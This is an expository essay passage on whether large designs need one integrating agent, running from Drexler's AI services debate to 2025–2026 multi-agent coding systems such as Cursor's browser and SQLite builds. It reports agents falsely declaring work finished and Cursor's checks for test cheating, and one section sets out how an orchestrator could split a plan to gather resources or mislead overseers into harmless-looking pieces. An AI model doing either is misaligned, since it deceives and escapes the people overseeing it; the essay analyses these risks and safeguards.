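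Drexler argued that a large collection of services is not necessarily one big agent. Two services can compete for the same job, and a third can look for mistakes in their proposals. A client who distrusts one service's advice can ask a rival service, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent. But he also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it.

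### Design as a chain of tasks

Drexler applied the idea to engineering design by dividing the work into tasks that separate services could perform, even though it looks like a natural job for a single powerful planner.

Suppose the heating company's manager wants comfortable rooms and batteries that last. One service discusses this with the manager and produces a rough concept. A second turns the concept into a formal specification, perhaps that rooms must stay within one degree of the setting and the battery must last two years. Other services then repeatedly propose a design, simulate it and score it against both the specification and requirements too obvious to mention. A library keeps good designs for later use. Further services screen the best candidates and compare them with rivals, and the developers receive feedback on the installed product.

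This chain could correct the sensor team's mistake. If the simulation covers the whole house, a design that sends one reading every fifteen minutes scores poorly on comfort, however long its battery lasts. No service in the chain needs goals for the product, or even a task that lasts longer than one round of the cycle.

But the result depends on the specification covering the whole product. If the company orders a sensor, a panel and an app from three separate chains, each will optimise its own piece, as OS/360's programmers did. The score would also have to penalise a product in which "Away" has two meanings, so somebody would have to anticipate that problem. Drexler noted that designing a system out of diverse subsystems requires substantially different methods from designing a chip or an airframe. His scheme could therefore include a system architect as one specialist among many.

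### How much a coordinator has to know

Drexler thought coordination was a fairly narrow skill. A company that builds and runs a chemical plant needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. He argued that merging their daily work would gain little, and that the knowledge needed to manage across their tasks overlaps only slightly with the specialists' own. This resembles the idea of a nearly decomposable system in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity*, which Drexler later cited in support of his view.

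The history of engineering only partly supports Drexler. George Low thought one person could understand the link between the Saturn rocket and the Apollo spacecraft, but aircraft engine makers kept their own experts in the controls they bought from outside. How much a coordinator has to know therefore depends on how predictably the parts affect one another. The coordinator of Drexler's chemical plant would need to know little about the chemistry if it were settled, but much more if the chemists kept changing the reaction.

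Drexler also pointed to a translation system that Google researchers described in 2017. It contained thousands of small neural networks, called *experts*, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language, though nobody had assigned them any. This arrangement can increase a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation per sentence.

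The example shows that dividing labour is efficient, but not that separately developed services will fit together. The researchers trained the experts and the manager together, on the quality of the final translation, so each part adapted to the others. The heating company's three services would not be trained together.

### Matching tasks to services by similarity

If there are thousands of services, something has to decide which one gets a task. Drexler suggested using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, an image or some other item, so that similar items get similar lists. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers. A common way to compare two of them, **q** and **k**, is

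similarity = (**q** · **k**) / (|**q**| |**k**|),

where the top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The value is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

In a small example, each task and service is a vector of three numbers, for device programming, phone screens and heating. The task "write the Away function for the wall panel" is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the same task for the app is (0, 0.8, 0.6). A service that programs devices is (1, 0, 0), and one that builds phone screens is (0, 1, 0). All four vectors have length 1. The panel task scores 0.8 with the device service and 0 with the phone service, while the app task scores 0 and 0.8, so both tasks go to the right specialist.

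This method works at a very large scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that searches more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. If no service is close to a task, the system can pass it to a service that develops new services.

Even perfect matching does not make the two "Away" functions agree, because each score depends on only one task and one service. Whether the functions agree depends on both outputs, which do not exist yet when the system chooses the services.

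The chance of accidental agreement can be low. Suppose "Away" has three reasonable meanings, and each service picks one at random. They agree in one case out of three. Sending both tasks to the same service helps if it has a favourite meaning, but a service that keeps no memory between tasks may still choose differently the second time. If it picks its favourite 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, two requests agree with probability

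0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66%.

If the choices are independent, a product with ten such shared ideas would be consistent throughout in only about 1.6% of cases (0.66¹⁰), even though every individual output could pass its own tests.

The solution is to put the same definition of "Away" in both requests. Drexler's scheme allows this because a request can include conditions as well as a subject. But that definition is a design rule, and someone has to notice that both tasks need it before sending them out. Drexler did not claim that matching was enough, and he wrote that coordinating other services and giving users a seamless interface to them would itself be a service.

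### The objection that integration brings the agent back

Ngo doubted that this coordinating service could stay as limited as the others. He argued that "many complex tasks don't easily decompose into separable subtasks", and used writing his own article as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas through conversations and reading, which he had to keep in mind as he wrote and which he kept revising. So he did not see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the article.

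This is close to Brooks's reason for giving a manual to one or two writers. Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, the role of each module, because he expected systems that learned their own internal structure to work better. He accepted that the best AI might well consist of many modules.

Ngo's second point was about what he called an "overseer", a service that combines other services to carry out new tasks. He thought this would "require a broad understanding of the world" and excellent planning. It would probably also need to work for as long as a complicated plan took, so its job might have no natural end. An overseer with a goal could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by building the overseer out of bounded services too, and that they would then disagree about whether it could compete with a unified one.

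Drexler's probable answer has a further difficulty. If the overseer consists of several services, their decisions also have to agree, and the problem with "Away" recurs one level higher. The division has to end with a set of decisions small enough for one service to make in a single task, so the size of the design that one service can handle at once is important for the whole proposal.

The economist Robin Hanson quotes two other critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, his reply to the debate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based his objection on *end-to-end* training, in which developers train a whole system on its final result instead of designing and training the parts separately. Where this is possible, Shah wrote, "that will work better than a structured approach". End-to-end training had already done better in computer vision and language. He expected services to come first, because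 structured systems need less computation, but thought a single general agent would later outperform them at most tasks.

End-to-end training could in principle produce coherence without an architect, because it adjusts all the parts until the whole works well. However, it needs a way to score the result, and usually many attempts. A developer can score millions of translated sentences, but an operating system that people will use and extend for twenty years is much harder to score, so Shah's argument is weaker for large designs than for the tasks he named.

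Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic to Drexler, though Hanson describes him as only mildly persuaded. Drexler wanted people to use AI to help divide a project such as curing cancer into narrower goals, so they could check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checking might delay a cure by hours or months. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to prefer a single agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". He also wrote that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but "seems less important for ML" (machine learning).

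### Hanson's answer from the theory of the firm

Hanson thought the critics were repeating an old mistake about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms running everything, and many people still find that plausible. Economists have since studied why firms grow or stay small, partly by asking when a company should make something itself rather than buy it. Making it tends to be better if the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a useful contract for. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. According to Hanson, most scholars therefore do not expect unregulated firms to become huge.

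Hanson applied the same reasoning to AI services. A "lumpy" service does a wide range of tasks that separate services would do much less efficiently. He saw no reason to expect one lumpy service to take over everything, and pointed out that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure. He thought people who worried about large AI companies should remove the rules and taxes that favour large firms.

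This is a good answer to the idea that everything must merge into one agent. The heating company can buy its screws, batteries and even temperature chips from others. But by Hanson's criteria, it should probably keep the definition of "Away" and the choice of sensor interval in-house, since these need close coordination with everything else and are hard to specify in a contract. His argument therefore supports using many outside services around a small integrated core, whereas Boeing gave too much of the 787's core to its suppliers.

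The comparison with firms is also weak because some limits on company size may be looser for AI. Companies stay small partly because managers have limited time and lose track of what happens below them. A company can run many copies of an AI manager at once, and each can read far more than a person can, although copies working at the same time still have to keep their decisions consistent.

### One model behind many services

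Soon after the 2019 report, developers found that they could train a *foundation model* on a very broad range of material, then adapt it to particular tasks at a small fraction of the original cost. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the report had missed this approach, and said it had left him picturing companies training a new system from scratch for every task in the economy.

Barnett explained the difference with invented figures. Suppose building an AI for one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. One task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion by the first method and $1.009 trillion by the second. A company that can automate one task can then quickly automate many others. Barnett still expected some specialisation, because a large general model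 costs more to run than a small one made for a single job.

His criticism affects coherence in two ways. Services that descend from the same model are likely to behave similarly, so they may interpret "Away" the same way more often than unrelated services would. They may also make the same mistakes and miss them when checking each other's work, which would weaken Drexler's case for relying on competitors and critics.

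In the same year, Drexler published an assessment of how his report had aged. He thought its general account still fitted, since developers were adapting general models to limited roles through further training and instructions. He conceded that language models had turned out very differently than he had expected. One system could have very broad abilities, which weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, though he did not think this refuted it. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

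### From open agency to orchestrator

Drexler now preferred to describe an *open agency*, an organisation of AI systems with separate and visible roles. He thought its fairly stable patterns of delegation made it closer to what developers were building than his matching scheme was.

Drexler explains how it would work in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of two years of his essays. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, with advice from other systems that identify problems and clarify trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan in limited pieces, each with a defined budget and authority. Other systems assess the results, and the planners revise the plan. Drexler compares this with the way human institutions take on large projects. They can send spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody understands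 everything and "no unified agent controls the whole".

Apollo fits this description only in part, because knowledge was spread widely across the programme but a few people, such as Low and Phillips, made the final decisions. Drexler gives the corresponding authority to the people who choose the plan. But a plan leaves thousands of smaller questions open, and he says less about who settles those when two specialised systems give conflicting answers.

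Drexler came closer to an answer in his June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*. It discusses *orchestrators*, AI agents that divide a task, hand the pieces to other agents and combine or track their results. He expected large general models to take this role, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty". He compared them to the prime contractor for an aircraft, which relies on a chain of specialised producers.

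His economic argument is that the cost of training a model grows roughly with the square of its size. The cost is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the amount of training text, and a larger model needs proportionally more text. A model one-tenth the size therefore costs about a hundredth as much to train.

| Number of models for the same computation | Parameters per model | Parameters in total |
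|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion |

Many small models can therefore hold 10 to 100 times as much as one large model, provided they learn different things. Drexler acknowledged that the table leaves out the cost of collecting expert knowledge for each specialist and the cost of coordinating the specialists. He thought AI would reduce both. One of his examples was Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His evidence for wider adoption by industry was weak because it came from an AI-written digest that he had not checked, and he told readers not to cite its details as facts.

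By 2025 Drexler had moved towards Ngo's view that an overseer would need "broad understanding". In 2019 he had stressed how little a manager needs to know of the specialists' work, but his later orchestrator specialises in understanding, keeping track of context and high-level reasoning. Drexler still distinguished understanding from stored knowledge. He wrote that an orchestrator has to know what to ask, and that developers can limit what else it knows by filtering its training data and controlling which outside resources it may use.

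He also warned that a model specialised in orchestration "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities". Testing such a model on its own would therefore reveal little about what it could do with those resources.

### What Brooks's argument requires of an integrator

An integrator might have any of three properties. With **a view of the whole design**, it knows every decision that binds the parts. With **continuity over time**, it stays from the first decision to the last change and remembers what happened in between. With **goals of its own**, it has aims that its client did not set and that outlast the job, such as keeping its position or gaining more resources.

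Human chief architects have all three, so we cannot tell from the histories of OS/360, Toyota and Linux which one makes a design coherent. Brooks never had to separate them, because any architect he could have hired had all three.

He wanted one mind because users need uniform ideas and because a specification involves countless small decisions. Both reasons mainly support the first property, since whoever makes one of those decisions has to know about the others it might contradict. Dividing the system into modules reduces the need to know about other decisions but does not remove it, as the two "Away" buttons showed.

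For continuity, a design decision has to last until the final part is finished, even if the person who made it has left. The builders of Reims Cathedral, for example, followed an old plan. An AI service could read the specification, settle one question, record the answer and the reasons for it, and stop. The next service would start from the updated record.

The drawback is that every new service has to learn the design first, a problem Brooks also saw in sharing design work. A person may need two months to do this, so replacing the architect after every decision would be absurd. If an AI service can read the specification in two minutes, 1,000 decisions add about 33 hours of reading, which a company could easily accept.

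If many services work at once, however, two of them may answer the same open question differently before either answer reaches the record. A person or system has to put related decisions in order, which removes part of the advantage of having many services. Written records are also incomplete, because an architect may have a feeling for what suits a design without being able to write it down. A successor who knows only the recorded reasons may apply them too literally. The design must therefore stay consistent over time even if the designer changes, and keeping the same designer is useful to the extent that the record is incomplete.

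Brooks's argument gives the least support to the idea that the integrator needs its own goals. An architect needs a standard for deciding whether more comfortable rooms are worth three years of battery life, but the client can provide it. Brooks wanted architects to serve the user, and he directed his warning about second systems at architects who put in too much of what they personally liked.

The best argument for giving an integrator a stake in the outcome comes from the car industry. Clark and Fujimoto's strongest project managers started disputes when a design drifted from its concept, and Nakamura risked his position to defend the cars he believed in. An integrator with no stake might give way whenever a specialist objected. But a company can order an AI integrator to defend a concept until the client changes it, and firm commitment to that assigned goal does not require the integrator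 to want anything after the job is over.

Brooks's premises therefore imply a need for something that can see the whole design and has the authority to settle disputes, which other people can grant, limit and take back. They also imply a need for a reliable record of decisions and a standard, which somebody else may set. They do not imply a need for a single agent with purposes of its own.

### A full view and wide authority

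There is a strong case that an orchestrator with a full view of a project and authority to direct every service on it would still be as dangerous as the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

An assigned goal can do as much harm as one the system developed itself. Ngo imagined a company that finds its chief executive no longer improves on AI advice, removes the executive to save time, and leaves a combined system with the instruction to maximise shareholder value. Limiting each service to a short task would not necessarily help. A planner that works for an hour can write a ten-year plan that includes gathering resources or misleading the people who might stop it. Each service carrying out the plan would receive one harmless-looking piece, and information hiding, which makes modular design work, would keep it from detecting what the whole plan would do.

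The record that replaces a permanent architect also brings back some of the danger. If every new service reads the same log and continues from the last entry, a long series of short tasks can serve one aim as persistently as a single agent would. Some people will want that persistence. An investor who wants as much money as possible with as little supervision as possible has little use for a service that stops. The guide *how and why to read drexler on ai*, which recommends reading Drexler's essays in full, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored.

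In Drexler's defence, a system can take a wide view and still have a limited aim. An orchestrator that designs a heating controller has finished when the controller meets its specification. If its instructions include a budget, doing the job well means using fewer resources. Its plans are also written down for other systems and people to read, whereas an agent's plans may be hidden inside one network. The client can get rival plans from several orchestrators, have other systems criticise them, and reject them all.

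Drexler does not think the critics would easily conspire with the planners, because developers can give the two groups different training and opposing jobs, restrict their communication, and keep them from remembering earlier encounters. NASA limits its project managers in a similar way, by funding its chief engineers separately. A company could likewise let an orchestrator decide what "Away" means but not let it raise its own budget, choose its own reviewers or extend its own assignment.

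These safeguards may fail if the planner and its critics come from the same foundation model, because they may overlook the same danger even without conspiring. People also cannot review everything. Torvalds already has to trust his maintainers on nearly all changes to Linux. A large team of AI services could make decisions much faster, so human reviewers would have to rely on other AI systems to choose which decisions they review.

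Drexler's case is stronger for projects that end. An AI integrator needs authority over the design, but it doesn't need control over money, reviewers or the length of its assignment, and without that control it has much less power to do harm. But successful software seldom has an end. The maintainers of Linux, for example, still have to decide which changes fit the design. An AI integrator in their position would have a full view of the system, a complete record of the work and a job with no natural end. It would be much closer to the agent Drexler warned about, unless its authority expired regularly and its owners decided each time whether to renew it.

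## AI agents building large programs together, 2025–2026

In June 2025, when Drexler's essay on orchestrators appeared, two AI companies gave developers seemingly opposite advice about using them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a research tool in which one agent directs several others, and reported that it far outperformed a single agent.

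### A bird and a list of directors

Walden Yan, one of Cognition's founders, used the phone game Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird between green pipes, to show how agents working separately can build parts that don't fit together. In his example, an orchestrator asks one agent to build the background and another to build the bird. The first draws scenery that belongs in Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original. Whoever combines the pieces must then reconcile two misunderstandings. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which reports on a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as it passes between players.

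Yan argued that every action contains unstated decisions. An agent that draws a pipe also chooses a style, a scale and a speed, and another agent that has seen only a short description of its own task cannot know about those choices. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, he wanted agents to share the full record of their work instead of single messages. For coding, he preferred one agent that does everything in order. Brooks had a similar reason for letting only one or two people write the System/360 manual.

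Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* covers research, a different kind of task from building a program. It reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running the smaller Sonnet 4, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in a stock index. Finding one company's directors doesn't depend on finding another's, so the helpers could search separately and send their findings to the lead agent.

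Anthropic did not recommend the same arrangement for programming. It wrote, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, that most coding tasks can be split into fewer parallel parts than research can, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* concluded that the two companies largely agreed, because reading is easier to divide among agents than writing.

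Cognition moved closer to Anthropic's position within a year. In March 2026, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* announced a main Devin that divides a large job, assigns the pieces to other Devins, resolves conflicts and combines the results. In April, Yan wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now worked, in which several agents contribute ideas but, in Cognition's words, "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent at a time changes the code. According to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, Cognition's reviewing agent found an average of two bugs in each batch of changes, 58% of them severe. Brooks and Raymond had also wanted many people to look for problems and few to decide what to do about them.

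### Equal agents and a shared file

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, let hundreds of agents write to the same program at once, which Yan had advised against. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, began the work as a side project to build a web browser from scratch. He chose a browser because its many subsystems have to work together. He described the work in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and in more detail the next month in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

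Lin started with one agent, had it write a detailed plan, and then repeatedly told it to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the plan and reported success long before the browser was finished.

Lin next gave many agents equal status and one shared file, where each could see what the others were doing, claim a task and record its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Lin then dropped the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but a change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime.

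This reduced the waiting but left a more serious problem. With nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for building a whole feature. They had a common memory in the file, but no agent had the authority to settle a question for the others.

Lin therefore separated the roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor was responsible for finishing it, workers carried out single tasks, and a judge decided after each round whether to continue. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change when agents learned something new. Lin then removed the judge and let the executor do the planning as well. The executor now had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review and merge code, and decide when the project was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers'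 jobs itself and declare the browser finished before it was.

### Cursor keeps the planner and removes the integrator

In the arrangement that worked, a *root planner* is responsible for everything the user asked for. It studies the current state of the program and issues tasks, but writes no code and does not see which worker takes which task. It gives any large part of the job to a subplanner, which is responsible for that part and can divide it again. Each worker has its own copy of the code and has no information about the wider system. When it finishes, it sends the planner one report that includes any doubts and departures from the task. Brooks had recommended much the same hierarchy of architects for very large products.

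The system had also included an integrator, a separate agent that checked every change against the whole program and merged it. Lin found that it "quickly became an obvious bottleneck". At its peak, the system recorded about 1,000 changes an hour. Even at 30 seconds per change, an integrator could handle only 120 an hour. Lin removed the integrator and let the workers merge their own changes.

Cursor kept the agent that decided what to build and removed the one that checked everything the others had built. Doubling the number of workers doubles the changes an integrator must inspect, while a root planner can pass most of the extra decisions down to subplanners. Torvalds avoids the integrator's problem in a similar way, by personally selecting only about 1% of the changes that enter Linux.

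Removing the gate meant accepting some errors. When Lin required every change to be completely correct, one typo could stop the whole system because many agents would try to fix it and overwrite one another's work. Without that rule, the error rate stayed small and steady. He suggested having an agent regularly copy the program and repair the copy for release.

The agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Outsiders were sceptical at first, partly because Cursor had published no instructions for building the browser and its automatic checks were failing. After Cursor added instructions, the programmer Simon Willison built the browser and opened Google's home page and his own site. He found the pages legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near a search button. The parts worked together well enough for the browser to run, but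 it was far from finished.

Lin traced several of the browser's larger faults to his own instructions. The first version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. He had asked the agents to implement the web's technical standards, so they spent time on features that few sites use. They also neglected speed until he asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits. A root planner can see the whole project and still make poor trade-offs if nobody has told it what matters. The heating company's sensor team had the same problem with its battery target, but unlike that team, Cursor's planner had the authority to correct the mistake.

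### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor reported a more careful test of an improved system. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but not its source code, its tests, a working copy or internet access.

Cursor measured the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known, and hid the test suite's existence from the agents. After each run, Lin's team also inspected the code for cheating and checked that the agents had not built only the parts the tests covered.

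The team compared its old and new systems using the same models and the same amount of time. In two of the four combinations, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, did both the planning and the workers' tasks. In the other two, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 did the planning, and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the workers' tasks.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by the four-hour cutoff, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
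| Packages (Grok 4.5) | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |
| Merge conflicts (Grok 4.5) | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file (Grok 4.5) | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of engine code (Fable 5 and Composer 2.5) | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code (Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5) | 19,013 | 4,645 |

A *package* here is roughly one major component, and SQL is the language users write queries in. Three packages for SQL are a clear sign that planners had duplicated one another's work. Conflicts arise when agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways. Agents in the old Grok run made changes about 70 times as fast as those in the new one, but much of that activity was agents colliding, and Lin paused the old run early.

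Every new combination eventually answered all the queries correctly. The old system with Fable 5 did too, but it needed 6.5 times as much code as the new one. A program can therefore pass all its tests despite very poor internal unity, much as both of the heating company's "Away" buttons passed theirs.

The line counts are only a rough measure. SQLite has about 150,000 lines, so the agents' small versions probably omit or simplify much that query tests do not measure, such as speed or recovery after a power failure. The figures also seem to come from one run of each system per combination, and Cursor was testing its own product. Still, the new system did better in all four combinations, and the differences in conflicts and duplication are too large to dismiss easily as luck.

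The experiment provides little evidence about inventing a design, because SQLite's manual already specified what the user would see, which is what Brooks meant by architecture. A handful of people led by D. Richard Hipp had worked out that design over more than twenty years. Cursor's planners still had to give the implementation a unified structure.

Planning's share of the cost depended heavily on which model the workers used. With Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5 working, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, it cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Planning therefore cost about $930 in the first run and $1,190 in the second, while the workers cost about 23 times as much in the second. Lin concluded that only a few moments in a large task need the best models, mainly the first division of the work, the design decisions and certain trade-offs.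 However, saving on planning can raise the total cost. The Fable 5 planner used far less text than the Opus 4.8 planner, but its workers used several times as much, and that run cost substantially more.

### How the agents settled shared questions

The most damaging fault in the old system was what Lin calls *split-brain design*, in which two planners without information about each other build the same concept in different ways. Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves and to divide the work they delegate so that no two parts require the same decision. A planner that gave the heating panel to one subplanner and the app to another would have to define "Away" first. As with any other design rule, it could do so only if it identified that both parts needed the definition.

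Sometimes two planners did know of each other and kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Merging the files could not help, because the planners disagreed about the design. Cursor has agents write their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. The compiler checks that the reference is valid. If two planners write contradictory documents, another agent, the *reconciler*, merges them, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references.

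This is a stronger version of Brooks's shared declarations, because the reference points to a decision's meaning as well as its form. The compiler can confirm that the app's code refers to the definition of "Away", but not that the code follows it. The method also fails if a programmer, human or AI, leaves out the reference because they do not realise a decision applies.

Cursor uses a neutral agent, which wrote neither of the competing changes, to resolve ordinary merge conflicts. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July he had found them bad at it because they tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The neutral agent does some of the old integrator's work without creating the same bottleneck, because it handles only changes that conflict, while the integrator had to handle every change.

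Many conflicts occurred in very large files that hundreds of agents used but none was responsible for. Workers can now report such a file. The system then blocks changes to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller modules.

Cursor also had to encourage some disruptive changes, because agents had learned from work on human projects to leave central code alone even when it needed changing. An agent may now make a focused change outside its own task, even if this breaks other parts of the program, as long as it leaves a comment explaining why. When the program no longer compiles, each affected agent follows the error to the comment and updates its own part. This spreads a decision without a meeting or an announcement, but it works only for changes that the compiler can detect, and redefining "Away" would not cause a compiler error.

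The last of these measures is the *Field Guide*, a folder of notes that the agents write for one another. Every agent receives the folder's index when it starts. The agents decide what to include, but a limit on the number of lines keeps the notes from growing like the five-foot workbook that OS/360's programmers had. Lin thinks the most useful entries record surprises, because a model's training already covers the ordinary facts of programming.

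Reviewers look for remaining mistakes. Some see everything the worker did, some see only its output, and some see only the code. Cursor also tried reviewers based on different models. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but the different kinds complemented one another. This partly eases the concern that a planner and its reviewers will share blind spots, though he doesn't report how many errors each kind found.

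Cursor introduced these remedies together, along with new software for recording changes, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Splitting large files might account for most of the fall in conflicts, for example, and better instructions to planners for most of the fall in duplication. To find out, Cursor would have to repeat the runs, leaving out one remedy each time.

### How much an orchestrator should remember

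Lin suspects that his system scales well mainly because of how it uses memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. A single agent on a large project has to keep both the overall goal and the details of its current task in its context. Dividing the work leaves planners, which never write code, more room for the design and lets workers, which never plan, concentrate on one piece.

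In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a session in which he saw that separation fail. An orchestrator was directing four agents. To check on their progress, it twice fetched an agent's complete working record, amounting to tens of thousands of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Nearly all of that text was irrelevant to the orchestrator's work, but it stayed in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session.

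Two of the four agents also needed to understand the same part of the program, and each had to learn it separately. Garg now recommends dividing work by the knowledge it requires, so that tasks that rely on the same knowledge go to the same agent. This resembles Brooks's point that everyone who shares a design job must first learn about the problem.

Yan wanted agents to share full records so that decisions would not be lost, while Garg found that full records did harm. The two positions can be reconciled because most of what an agent writes while working is not a decision, and Cursor's design documents pass on only the decisions. It is still hard to recognise which choices other agents will need to know about, because an agent drawing a pipe, for example, may not think of the pipe's style as a decision.

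Garg acknowledges that his evidence comes from one session and partly from the orchestrator's assessment of its own mistakes, but it suggests a more precise answer to the question that divided Drexler and Ngo. An orchestrator needs information about the decisions and the reasons for them, but it may do its job better with few details of how the workers carry them out.

### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

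Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had more success with equal agents than Lin did. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

Carlini used no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the project. If another agent had already claimed that task, Git forced the second agent to choose a different one. Most agents took the next obvious problem.

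Carlini used a newer model than Lin and a separate claim file for each task, and either may have helped. The agents also had less to decide. The C language already existed, and good test suites and GCC, an established compiler, largely took the place of an architect by showing the correct behaviour. Carlini specified some of the internal design himself, including the form the compiler translates a program into before optimising it.

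The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Each agent had been working on a different test failure, but the kernel was one enormous task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. To solve this, Carlini had most of the kernel's files compiled with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs. The agents could then work on parts of the problem separately, as with Simon's faulty safe, in which each dial clicks at the right number. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately, and Carlini needed another technique to find those.

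Despite the tests, the agents often wrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the overall design and restructure the code. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the result and was generally impressed, considering it a competent textbook implementation. According to Willison's link blog for 22 February 2026, Lattner concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

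The project eventually reached the limits of what the agents could maintain. New features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before, and Carlini tried hard to solve this but could not fully do so. The compiled programs were also slower than those GCC produced with all its optimisation switched off. One small part of Linux has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced correct code of more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC had to compile that part instead. The size of that code depends on the whole compiled output, so no agent could solve the problem by making one more function correct.

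### Copies, new designs and a game

Several other large builds took their design from existing software. In the spring of 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig into Rust. This took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Willison reports that the change added more than a million lines, and that Sumner checked it with a test suite of a million assertions and with agents that looked for faults in one another's work. Anthropic has used the new version in its own coding tool since June, and hardly anyone noticed the switch.

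The old Zig program held most of Bun's design, and Sumner was struck by how closely the new code matched it. He supervised the process himself. When he saw a mistake, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. He worked more like someone who maintains design rules than like Brooks's surgeon.

In November 2026, Amazon released a program that imitates its cloud services on a developer's own computer, so developers can test software without paying for the real services. A large group of agents made 29,684 changes to it in the first three weeks. Amazon's existing services determined how the program should behave, regardless of who arranged its code. *Fragments* (Fowler, May 2026) had described a similar project, in which a group copied the behaviour of a COBOL compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust within three days.

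Copying is easier to check than invention, so these projects offer little evidence about where a new design comes from. Graham Dumpleton's Wrapture, a tool for testing and observing Python programs, is a better example. AI wrote all of its code and documentation. Dumpleton, who had worked on such tools for many years and knew exactly what he wanted, called the AI "the means of producing it rather than the source of the design".

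Anthropic's replacement for Git, which it described in October 2026, also had human designers. Seven people built it with Claude and moved the company's code to it within five months. They used AI reviewers extensively, but engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system for hypothetical problems. Brooks described a similar temptation as the second-system effect.

Spawn, an online game in which players change the world by describing what they want, comes closest to having agents in charge of a new product. Its developer, Jacob Sansbury, says agents change the live game at least once an hour and cost more than $3 million a month. About 60% of their work starts with an error, a bug report, a feature request or something odd in the logs. One agent classifies each reported bug as a real fault, something to leave alone, or intended behaviour that needs a decision. Sansbury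 thinks the short cycle helps because an agent can keep track of only a few hours of work.

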